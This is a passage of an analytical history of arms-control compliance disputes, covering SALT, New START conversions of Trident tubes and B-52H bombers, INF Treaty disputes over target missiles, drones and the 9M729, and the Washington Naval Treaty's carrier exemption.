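The two governments discussed complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum they created in 1972. In July 1979 the State Department published an account of the complaints made under SALT I and the ABM Treaty, and the U.S. Senate reprinted it in a hearing on SALT II.

One American complaint concerned the cap of 15 ABM test launchers. The Soviet Union had more than 15 when it signed the treaty and took several out of service in 1972. After agreed dismantling procedures took effect in July 1974, it reported that it had followed them, but American intelligence indicated that it had not fully done so for several launchers. The State Department conceded that reactivating those launchers would have had no strategic significance and treated the matter as inaccurate reporting. The department's account includes no Soviet reply.

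The lack of an agreed list of ABM ranges led to a dispute in October 1975, when the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where its test missiles came down. The United States identified it as an ABM radar, which the treaty allowed only at a deployment area or a recognised test range, and Kamchatka was not on the American list of 1972. The Soviet Union replied that Kamchatka was a "current" range because a range with instrument radars had existed there when the treaty was signed. An older ABM radar already on the site partly supported this claim. The United States accepted Kamchatka as a test range, and the Soviet Union confirmed that it and Sary Shagan were its only two.

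The two sides then agreed on how to add other test ranges. Under an agreed statement of the Standing Consultative Commission, a government that put an ABM launcher or radar antenna at a new range had to notify the other and clear up any questions, after which the range counted as "additionally agreed". In 1972 the United States had understood those words to require prior agreement between the governments. The new procedure, which the Soviet *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* dates to 1 November 1978, required only notice and clarification. It made the location of test ranges clearer but gave the other side less power to block a new one.

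Instrument radars led to a more delicate dispute. Both sides had agreed that the ABM Treaty did not limit non-ABM radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking missiles flying into an ABM test range. The radar might have been measuring the tests, as the treaty allowed, or unlawfully gathering data to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence. The Soviet Union replied that it had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM role and that the treaty permitted instrument radars. The tracking stopped soon afterwards, but the United States had not established its purpose.

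Testing could also shorten the time a country needed to break out of the treaty, even if it never exceeded 15 launchers, because the cap did not limit what engineers learned at the range. Howard Stoertz, an American intelligence official, told the Senate that the Soviet Union was developing ABM launch sites that it could build in about six months instead of four or five years. He thought this was a precaution in case either side abandoned the treaty.

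In early 1977 American satellites found a large net over an ICBM test silo that Soviet crews were converting. The United States objected that the net could hide changes in the silo's dimensions, which SALT I restricted. The Soviet Union replied that SALT I did not apply to the activity, but later took the net down. SALT II removed the ambiguity by expressly applying its ban on deliberate concealment to testing and by prohibiting both sides from covering ICBM silos with shelters that blocked the other's view.

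In 1975 the Soviet Union raised a similar doubt about 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers, which the United States had taken out of service by the end of 1966 and left out of its count. The United States replied that they were obsolete and could not return to use quickly. SALT II exempted all 177 by number. But Ambassador Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that some were substantially intact and that Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys".

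The most serious accusation involved the SS-16, a mobile ICBM that the Soviet Union promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy. A list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record includes the secret deployment of 100 to 200 SS-16s at the Plesetsk test range. If true, that would have been at least four times the number of missiles that START later allowed across all of a country's test ranges after 2001.

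The US government was more cautious. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that a review of seven Soviet compliance issues had found "violations and probable violations" (Reagan Library, 1984). His administration put the SS-16 in the "probable" group. The *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) shows that American officials still had to decide whether to pursue the matter at the commission's October 1985 session. By early 1986, according to Gertz (1986), a US report had found that Soviet crews were probably removing SS-16s and their equipment from Plesetsk. The report cited this as confirmation that the missiles had been deployed there.

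In October 1985, the Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman Vladimir Lomeiko said, "No deployment has taken place that could be considered a breach ..." (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*). He was answering a charge about the newer SS-25, but his wording was broad enough to cover the SS-16. The Federation of American Scientists argued in a March 1984 newsletter, prepared by Pike, that none of the disputes in Reagan's report seemed beyond resolution.

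Part of the difficulty was that the same missile could be at Plesetsk for testing, storage or use in war. SALT II did not limit the number of missiles at a test range, so the accusation depended on what the SS-16s were for and whether they could fire. Under START's later cap, a hundred missiles at test ranges would have been a violation whatever their purpose.

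## The New START dispute over converted launchers and bombers

When New START entered into force in February 2011, the United States had 1,124 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers, and it had seven years to cut that total to 800. Some of the cuts were easy because about 100 ICBM silos had stood empty for years, and the Air Force planned to fill them with gravel. To cut further without scrapping submarines and aircraft it still wanted, the United States converted some launchers and bombers.

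In September 2015 the Air Force announced that it had begun altering B-52H bombers so that they could carry only conventional weapons. The programme took 30 operational aircraft out of the count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The Navy took four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines out of use:

14 × 4 = 56 tubes

Crews removed the gas generators, which produce the pressure that pushes a missile out of its tube, and bolted the covers shut. The submarines went on carrying nuclear missiles in their other 20 tubes.

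By September 2017 the American total was exactly 800. *New START Data* (Kristensen, 2017) attributed the latest reductions to the converted bombers and missile tubes. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department later reported 652 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,350 warheads and the same total of 800 for the treaty deadline of 5 February 2018.

On the day of the deadline, Russia announced that it had met the limits and objected to how the United States had done so. On 27 February, its Foreign Ministry said the dispute covered 56 Trident II launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, according to the state news agency TASS. The 41 bombers probably included about 11 retired aircraft in desert storage as well as the 30 in service. The ministry still objected in October, saying "We cannot verify that" about the American claim to have reached the agreed levels, according to TASS (2018).

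### What New START required of a conversion

Under START, the Navy could remove a submarine's launch tubes from the count only by cutting out the whole missile section, which more or less destroyed the submarine. New START's negotiators chose cheaper methods. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 2010 the two governments cared more about maintaining cooperation than about preventing every possible evasion.

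Under New START's Protocol, converted launchers had to be incapable of launching ICBMs or SLBMs, and converted bombers had to be incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. The country converting them also had to do the work in a way that let the other side confirm the result.

To convert a submarine tube, a country could make the tube too short or too narrow for the smallest SLBM the country deployed, or remove equipment needed for a launch, such as the gas generator. To convert a bomber, it could alter the weapons bays and the attachment points under the wings, alter the launching equipment fitted there, or devise its own procedure. Converted bombers had to look different from nuclear-armed bombers of the same type and, unless the two governments agreed otherwise, had to use a different base.

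If the other side found a procedure ambiguous or inadequate, the owner had to demonstrate it. For submarines that kept some working tubes, the owner also had to hold an exhibition of a converted tube and an unconverted one to show inspectors the difference. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the other side had no right to reject the procedure. The Protocol also set no standard that a demonstration had to meet.

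### The argument over reversibility

Russia's main complaint was that the United States could reverse the conversions. The tubes were still in the submarines at full size, and a shipyard could refit the gas generators and unbolt the covers. Russia wanted proof that the conversion permanently ruled out nuclear use. It argued that without such proof it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were "incapable", so both should still count under the treaty.

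The United States replied that New START did not require a conversion to be irreversible. The treaty's list of permitted methods supports this reading, since it includes removing a part, which an owner can usually put back. American officials also argued that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes remained disabled for as long as the treaty lasted.

The treaty's text supports the United States on whether conversions had to be permanent, but Russia had a better case on its right to confirm the results. That right meant little if the United States could stop counting converted launchers and bombers whether or not Russia was satisfied.

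The negotiators had handled this problem more carefully for four older Trident submarines, which the United States had already refitted to carry conventional cruise missiles. The United States had to exhibit each one within three years. Russian inspectors visiting a base for nuclear-armed submarines could then re-examine any of the four that were there, up to six times in total and at most twice for any one submarine. For the 56 newer conversions, Russia had to rely on the exhibition and its ordinary quota of 18 inspections a year.

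Converted bombers are harder to check than converted missile tubes because much of the difference between a nuclear and a conventional B-52H is in the wiring and the equipment that arms a nuclear weapon. An inspector can see that a connector is missing but cannot easily confirm that the Air Force has no replacement in storage.

The two governments discussed the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's private forum for such questions. The United States demonstrated its procedures, but Russia was not satisfied and wanted it to do more. In 2017 they apparently considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but they did not issue one. In February 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, accused Washington of stonewalling repeated requests for a verifiable way to rule out a return to nuclear use, according to MPR News (2019).

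### Four training silos

The other disagreement concerned four silos that crews used for training at the three American ICBM bases. Training silos counted toward the limit of 800, but the United States did not report these four.

The Protocol defined a silo training launcher as a "full-scale" silo launcher meant for training. The United States argued that the four silos, although built as replicas of real ones, could not launch a missile and so were not full-scale launchers. Russia accused the United States of arbitrarily renaming them "training silos", a category that does not appear in the treaty. Its Foreign Ministry gave the number of silos as four only in the Russian version of its statement.

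The American reading is plausible, because a structure that cannot launch anything is hard to describe as a full-scale launcher. However, the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START, so it owed Russia an explanation of what had changed. One of the bases, F.E. Warren in Wyoming, had once offered the public a tour of its training silo, and a visit would probably have settled whether the silos could launch missiles.

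### The American total with the disputed items

If every disputed item had counted, the American total on 5 February 2018 would have been:

800 + 56 tubes + 41 bombers + 4 silos = 901

That is 101 above the limit, or 12.6 per cent. The other two limits would have been safe:

| What counted | Reported | With the disputed items | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 652 | 693 | 700 |
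| Deployed warheads | 1,350 | 1,391 | 1,550 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 901 | 800 |

The 693 figure assumes that all 41 bombers would have counted as deployed. If only the 30 aircraft in service had counted, it would have been 682. Neither the tubes nor the training silos affect this row, because the tubes held no missiles and training silos never counted as deployed. START counted empty launchers as if they were loaded, so under its rules the 56 tubes would have brought the deployed total to 749.

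The United States would have had trouble finding another 101 launchers and bombers to cut. In September 2016 it had 454 ICBM launchers and was reducing the number that held missiles to 400. Destroying the other 54 would have lowered the overall total from 901 to 847, still 47 over the limit of 800.

Ryabkov described the danger in warheads. In the worst case, he claimed, the converted tubes and bombers could carry 1,286 of them. He did not explain the figure, but one can come close to it by assuming eight warheads on each Trident missile and 20 cruise missiles on each B-52H:

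(56 × 8) + (41 × 20) = 1,268

New START would have counted far fewer, because it counted each bomber as one warhead. The same force comes to 448 + 41 = 489 warheads under its rules. Adding these to the 1,350 already deployed gives 1,839, which is 289 over the limit.

The United States also had an easier way to add warheads, which was to put more of them on missiles that already counted under the treaty. Its 12 operational submarines had up to 240 working tubes, and their missiles carried about 1,000 warheads in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. With eight warheads on every missile, they could have carried 1,920. That left room for some 900 more warheads, about twice what the 56 disabled tubes could have supplied. Russia had a real complaint about the count, but the conversions added only modestly to the American ability to break out of the treaty.

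### How the burden of proof shifted to Russia

Under New START, an item stayed in the count until its owner had converted or eliminated it, which in principle protected the other side. But in practice the owner chose the method, did the work and declared it finished, and the item then left the count. Russia could ask for a demonstration but could not return the item to the count.

Russia could win the argument only by showing that a sealed tube could still launch a missile, which it had no way to do. The submarine belonged to the US Navy, Russian inspectors could see only what the inspection rules allowed, and the decisive test would have been to refit the missing parts. The United States could point to bolts and missing equipment, but no inspection could establish what the US would do later.

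The United States dropped the four training silos from its reports by reading a definition differently than before, without needing to alter anything.

Under START, a launcher counted until its owner destroyed it by a prescribed method. This made such disputes less likely, but empty silos and disarmed submarines continued to count for years. START also capped the number of converted bombers. New START set no limit on converted bombers or converted launch tubes, so the number of items in dispute depended on how many the owner chose to convert.

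The negotiators could have avoided much of the dispute by requiring the other side's written acceptance before a converted item stopped counting toward the treaty's limits. But each government might have used this veto to delay its rival's reductions or extract concessions elsewhere. A cap on converted items would have carried less of that risk, because the two sides could have kept disagreeing about, say, 20 tubes without either gaining much.

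### From the halt in inspections to the end of the treaty

The dispute did not disrupt the treaty's routine work. Each side carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections in each of the first nine years, and the two sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Russian officials had indicated that the United States should address their concerns before any extension, but in February 2021 Russia agreed to extend New START for five years with the dispute unresolved. This suggests that Russia valued the limits on American forces more than a correction to the count.

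Inspections never resumed. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) recounts that Russia suspended its participation in them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty as a whole. The lack of inspections undermined the American answer on reversibility, which had relied on Russia's ability to keep checking. No Russian inspector looked at a converted tube or bomber for almost six years before the treaty ended, although Russia itself was responsible for much of that gap.

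New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the treaty allowed no second extension. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, Putin had proposed that both countries observe its main limits for another year, but Moscow received no formal reply. President Trump called the treaty a "badly negotiated deal" and wanted a new agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If that deal existed, it produced little, and when the six months were up the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject, according to a source cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

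Putin, Trump and China's President Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, but such a declaration does not limit any weapons.

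The end of the treaty also freed the United States to reverse the conversions. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reported that Air Force Global Strike Command had said it was prepared to restore nuclear capability to the whole B-52 fleet if ordered to. At the time, 30 of the 76 aircraft could carry only conventional weapons. The War Zone said it was unclear how much work would be needed to reopen the submarine tubes. But five days after the treaty expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. A submarine that already had 20 missiles could carry more only in reopened tubes.

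This bears out Russia's practical point that the conversions were reversible. It does not breach New START, which no longer applies, or show that the United States misread the text. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use this kind of spare capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He did not mention that Russia had suspended the treaty three years earlier.

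## Target missiles, armed drones and test launches under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, set a limit of zero, so a single missile that did not qualify for an exemption was enough to breach it. Under New START, which set its limits in the hundreds, each wrongly exempted launcher raised a total by one.

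The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Unlike a ballistic missile, a cruise missile flies on wings like a small pilotless aircraft. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Both countries could keep missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft. This caused trouble later, because naval missiles are often cheaper and easier to test on land.

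### The exemptions in the treaty

Article VII, in the text from the Reagan Library (1987), contained three main exemptions:

| What was exempt | Conditions | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | The type was developed and tested solely to hit objects above the Earth's surface | None |
| Test launches of missiles not meant for use on land | At a test site, from a fixed launcher used only for tests and distinguishable from launchers for banned missiles | None |
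| Research boosters | Four conditions, listed below | 35 launchers for each side |

Research boosters are rockets that carry experiments or act as targets. Each side could build them only from types of rocket stage that already existed, which the United States took to mean existing on 1 June 1988, when the treaty entered into force. Launching one did not count as testing a banned missile if:

1. its stages differed from those of the banned missiles that the treaty listed by name, such as the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20;
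2. the owner used it only for research and development, to test objects other than the booster itself;
3. the owner had no more than 35 launchers for such boosters at any one time;
4. the launchers were fixed, above ground and at research sites that the owner had declared.

Like the open pads for space rockets, these launchers would have made poor weapons. Each side also had to give at least ten days' notice of the date and place of a booster launch. But inspectors could not visit the research sites, and the treaty did not limit the number of boosters. START later limited both the missiles and the launchers at test ranges.

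The exemption for test launches was even looser. Article IX, which set out what each side had to report, did not require notice of these launches. The exemption also depended on where the owner intended to use the missile, which satellite images cannot show.

Article VI contained another exemption, which was checked much more closely. It allowed a longer-range missile to have one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two were not interchangeable. The Soviet Union needed this for the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the SS-20. Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), by the former Senate staff member Thomas Moore, attributes the permanent monitoring at factory gates to this exemption. American monitors watched the plant at Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20, and Soviet monitors watched a former Pershing plant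 in Utah. The ban had no end date, but all inspections under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*.

### Hera and other target missiles

Engineers testing a defence against intermediate-range missiles need a target that flies like those missiles. In the 1990s the United States built such a target, called Hera, from the second and third stages of the Minuteman II, a retired ICBM. Hera weighed about 10.8 tonnes at launch and had a maximum range of about 1,000 km. In a June 1999 test of the THAAD interceptor at White Sands, New Mexico, a Hera climbed to 314 km but travelled only 127 km downrange.

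Russia began objecting to the targets in 1999. Gennady Khromov, who had taken part in the INF negotiations, argued in armscontrol.ru's *The Use of "Hera" Missile Violates the INF Treaty* (2000) that the United States had needed an intermediate-range missile to test its defences and had built one. It could have used shorter-range missiles, rockets launched from aircraft or computer models instead, he wrote, but these would have been more complicated and expensive.

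Khromov also cited reports that Hera contained guidance parts from Pershing missiles. Hera did use a modified Pershing II guidance section, but this is a weak objection. The treaty required both sides to destroy the missiles and launchers but let them keep the guidance systems for other uses. The first condition on boosters also applied only to stages, and Hera's stages came from an ICBM that the INF Treaty did not cover.

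His better argument concerned the second condition. He held that the "objects" a booster could test were payloads it carried into the upper atmosphere or space. A target carries no such payload, since the missile itself is what the defence has to find and hit. The United States replied that the object under test was the defence system. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, dismissed the complaint as "chaff" in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13*.

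The American reading fits the wording better, because the condition excluded tests of the booster but did not require the booster to carry the object being tested. Khromov may have remembered correctly what the negotiators intended, but he cited no record of it.

The Russian Foreign Ministry later made a version of the complaint that is harder to answer. According to the Russian Embassy in Singapore's *Press release on the INF Treaty* (2019), some launches involved no interception, and the United States described them as tests of early-warning systems. The missiles completed a full flight, often with decoys and manoeuvrable reentry vehicles. The ministry argued that these launches were identical to weapon tests.

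Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces much of a State Department fact sheet giving the American answer. The United States said it had met all the conditions, had notified Russia and was developing its defences, not the targets. Even if all of this was true, the Pentagon would still have learned how the boosters performed. A government can check where a rocket stage came from or count launchers on the ground, but it cannot see which results of a flight the other side's engineers keep.

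Moore added that Russia had undermined its own complaint when it accepted five converted silos at Vandenberg under New START, which he described as launchers for targets. But New START exempted silos that the United States had already converted for interceptors, so Russia's acceptance is little evidence of its view of targets.

On 12 December 2019, after the treaty had ended, the United States launched a prototype ground-based ballistic missile from Vandenberg, and it flew more than 500 km. Reif and Bugos (2020) reported in *U.S. Tests Second Medium-Range Missile* that experts speculated the missile used the Castor IVB, a rocket motor from earlier space launches and target missiles. The launch took place within nine months of the contract award, a process that typically takes 24 months. Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, called the test "direct proof" of what Russia had been saying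 for years.

If the experts were right about the motor, the test shows that work on targets can shorten a weapon's development. That would not mean the earlier launches broke the treaty, which let both sides keep this kind of experience. The Pentagon did not plan to field the prototype, and the same motor had also launched satellites.

### Armed drones and the Aegis Ashore launchers

The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" for most of its route. The ban covered ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons and had a range within the treaty's limits. The American MQ-9 Reaper is uncrewed, flies on wings, carries missiles and bombs, and has a range of about 1,850 km. Russia raised the matter in the early 2000s and argued that such drones fitted the definition exactly. Its Foreign Ministry pointed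 out that the definition does not depend on how the vehicle takes off or whether it can fly more than once.

The United States answered that a "missile" flies only one way. Its armed drones (the Hunter, Shadow, Predator, Gray Eagle and Reaper) return to base and fly again, so in the American view the treaty did not restrict them. Wolfsthal was blunter: "a UAV [unmanned aerial vehicle] is a UAV. It is not a cruise missile."

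The dispute is over whether the word "missile" adds a requirement of its own or only names whatever meets the definition. The literal text of the definition supported Russia's reading, but the treaty's rule for measuring a cruise missile's range lends support to the American one. Article VII measured range as the distance from launch to "the point of impact" when the missile flew until its fuel ran out. This makes sense for a weapon that ends its flight by hitting something, but not for an aircraft that lands.

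Moore also argued that Russia had offered no evidence that any of the drones were weapon-delivery vehicles. This argument is less convincing, because the United States had been firing missiles from Predators in combat since 2001.

Both governments had practical reasons for their positions. Russia's reading would have banned much of the drone fleet that the United States regularly used. Russia said it had deployed no such drones and that research was not a violation. But the treaty banned flight tests and production as well as possession, so under its own reading Russia could have designed a long-range armed drone but not flown one.

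The American argument does not apply to one-way attack drones. Russia's Geran-2 dives into its target and can fly well over 1,000 km, so it would have counted as a ground-launched cruise missile under either reading. In *Saving the INF Treaty*, Mizin (2018) proposed creating a separate treaty category for attack drones, with its own definitions, and agreeing on technical limits for target missiles, but the two governments did neither.

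Russia's third complaint concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the US Navy's missile-defence system, with sites in Romania and Poland. Its launchers share parts with the Mk-41, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land-based launchers lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk and had never held or launched a banned missile. The treaty's wording supports this answer, because a launcher's status depended on what its type had contained, launched or tested. However, Russia could not check the software, and the US Army's Typhon system now uses a variant of the Mk-41 to fire Tomahawks from land.

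### The 9M729 cruise missile

The American complaint concerned the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. US intelligence saw Russia testing a cruise missile in 2008 but did not at first think it was illegal. Rose Gottemoeller, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, explained to a House committee in 2015 that Russia had every right to develop a new missile for ships or aircraft, and that the United States learned only later in the test series that this one was for use on land.

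American officials briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. They kept most details secret and did not publicly name the missile until late 2017.

The fullest public account came in November 2018 from Daniel Coats, who as Director of National Intelligence oversaw the US intelligence agencies. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, described the programme as follows:

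1. The Novator design bureau began secret development of the missile, probably by the mid-2000s.
2. Russia tested it from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km.
3. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, at distances under 500 km.
4. By 2015 it had completed the tests, and by late 2018 it had several battalions armed with the missile.

Coats thought Russia had arranged the tests to disguise what it was doing. Novator was developing similar, lawful cruise missiles and testing them at the same site, Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and Coats believed Moscow had counted on this work as cover.

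Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The Russian Foreign Ministry disputed this, saying that it had never hidden the missile and had confirmed its existence as soon as the United States named it.

In December 2017 the two governments met in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints. Mizin reports that the Russian delegation defended the tests there under Article VII(11), which exempts missiles not meant for use on land. In public, Russia maintained that it had never tested the 9M729 to a banned distance. Ryabkov said Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 km.

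The two defences can both be true only if the long flights involved a missile other than the 9M729, which Article VII(11) could not protect because Russia had deployed it on land. That is possible in principle. A 2014 Russian press report said that a 2,600-km test flight the previous year was of a naval cruise missile, launched from the ground to save money and make data easier to collect. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria more than 1,500 km away, so Russia certainly had a naval missile with that range. But Russia does not appear to have publicly told the United States which missile made the disputed flights, and Coats said that it refused to answer questions about them.

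Russia complained that the United States had not identified the suspect launches, dated 2008 and 2011, until October 2018, five days before President Trump announced that he would leave the treaty. According to Mizin, however, at the 2017 meeting the United States gave the date and place of a launch. The United States never published the flight data, so outsiders could not check its finding, which NATO's foreign ministers endorsed in December 2018.

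Mizin thought a deliberate violation was unlikely and suspected brinkmanship, perhaps to win concessions on missile defence. The deployment of several battalions is hard to reconcile with this view because it goes well beyond a bargaining move.

### How two permitted tests could produce a banned missile

Each of the two kinds of test that Coats described would have been lawful for a different missile:

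| | Tests from a fixed launcher | Tests from a mobile launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Distance flown | Well over 500 km | Under 500 km |
| Lawful for | A missile meant for ships or aircraft | A land-based missile that cannot fly 500 km |
| What engineers can learn | Engine performance, fuel use and navigation over a long flight | Whether the vehicle, the canister and the missile work together at launch |

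Together these tests cover nearly everything a designer needs to know. Once a cruise missile has left its canister and started its main engine, it flies much the same way whatever launched it, so Russia did not need to make a long flight from a mobile launcher, which would have been an obvious violation.

No single missile could qualify for both exemptions. If Russia intended to use the missile on land, the fixed-launcher tests were unlawful from the start. If the missile could fly 500 km or more, the mobile-launcher tests were also unlawful, however short the flights. The treaty defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, not the distance it had flown in tests.

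By the American account, the 9M729 therefore violated the treaty rather than exploiting a loophole, because Russia used an exemption as cover without meeting its conditions. The weakness was that this was hard to prove. The United States had to show that both test series used the same missile, when the designer had several similar missiles in development and inspectors had no right to examine any of them.

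Cruise missiles made range harder to determine because they can turn, circle and change altitude. One observed flight establishes only a minimum range, so analysts have to estimate the maximum from the missile's weight and fuel capacity. In January 2019, Russia displayed the 9M729's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. It said the missile was longer than an older model only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could determine the missile's range by looking at its canister.

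Russia would also have had a strong reason not to admit a violation. Once one launcher had fired a banned missile, the treaty banned every launcher of that type, which discouraged states from using the same launcher for lawful and banned missiles. Mizin pointed out that if Russia had tested the 9M729 from the launcher of its Iskander-M, a short-range missile system, it would have had to destroy all such launchers.

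Tighter conditions on fixed-launcher tests could have exposed the problem earlier. The treaty could have required each side to name the missile before the flight, show the other side an example and never fire that type from a mobile launcher. Russia would then have had to declare the missile as a naval or air-launched weapon in 2008, and its first appearance on a truck would have been a clear breach. The treaty already required ten days' notice for research boosters, which were less dangerous because their launchers could not move.

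### A ballistic missile tested beyond the upper limit

The ban was easier to get around with ballistic missiles. The treaty counted a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in tests. A single test flight beyond 5,500 km therefore made it an ICBM, which the treaty did not limit, even if every later test flight was shorter.

American senators noticed this in 1988. The chief US negotiator, Maynard Glitman, confirmed that a single long flight would be enough to exempt a missile from the ban. The State Department later added that the ban might still apply if the missile had made its long flight in a different configuration, for example with fewer warheads. It did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

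In May 2012 Russia flew a new missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 km. Its next two tests covered about 2,050 km each, and the second may have carried several warheads. Russia called the missile an ICBM. Russia may have flown the shorter tests to study whether the RS-26 could evade missile-defence radars, since both flights ended at Sary Shagan, where it tests such radars. The United States did not accuse Russia of violating the treaty with the RS-26.

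The RS-26 used a loophole in the INF Treaty, or something close to one. It would have counted toward New START's limits if Russia had deployed it, but a missile with a range just over 5,500 km is much more useful against Europe or Asia than against most of the United States. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The Pentagon said its design was based on the RS-26.

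### Withdrawal, the moratorium and the war in Ukraine

In October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days from 4 December to return to compliance.

The United States and Russia met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range if the United States demonstrated that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly.

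She was probably right about the 9M729, since Russia could have shown a missile with a smaller fuel tank or programmed a short flight. Similarly, the demonstration that Russia wanted in Romania could not have confirmed that the launchers would remain without the software to fire a Tomahawk.

The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. President Putin announced a matching suspension the same day, though the U.S. Department of Defense dates the formal suspension to 4 March. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

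Putin then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020, Putin proposed mutual inspections, which would have let NATO check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and let Russia examine the Aegis Ashore sites. No such inspections took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

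On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced the end of the moratorium. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reported that the ministry cited the American deployment of Typhon to the Philippines and its appearance in exercises in Australia. By then Russia may have had five battalions of 9M729s, one more than American officials had counted in 2019.

In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine in recent months. Another senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched it 23 times since August and twice in 2022. According to a Ukrainian military source, one missile flew more than 1,200 km on 5 October. These launches broke no treaty, since the INF Treaty had ended. A flight in 2025 cannot prove what happened in the tests of 2008 and 2011, and Russia could have modified the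 missile since then. But if the Ukrainian figure is correct, the missile can now fly at least two and a half times as far as the maximum that Ryabkov gave in 2018.

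## Small warships and small quantities of nuclear material

The missile treaties mostly exempted items because of how they were used. Other agreements exempt items because they are small, on the reasoning that one small warship or a few grams of plutonium poses little danger, but a government could collect many of them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 exempted small aircraft carriers and let each navy build as many as it liked. Nuclear safeguards agreements exempt small amounts of material but cap the total for the whole country.

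### Carriers under 10,000 tons

The Washington Treaty limited the battle fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Article VII, in the official British text from FCDO (1924), also capped each country's total aircraft carrier tonnage, at 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. These figures refer to standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores aboard but no fuel.

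The treaty, in a parliamentary print held by the National Library of New Zealand, defined an aircraft carrier as a warship "in excess of 10,000 tons" designed solely to carry aircraft. A ship of 10,000 tons or less therefore did not count as a carrier, even if aircraft could take off from it and land on it. Article XI limited other warships to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their total tonnage. The negotiators presumably expected small carriers to be of little use. Carriers were so new in 1922 that the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental.

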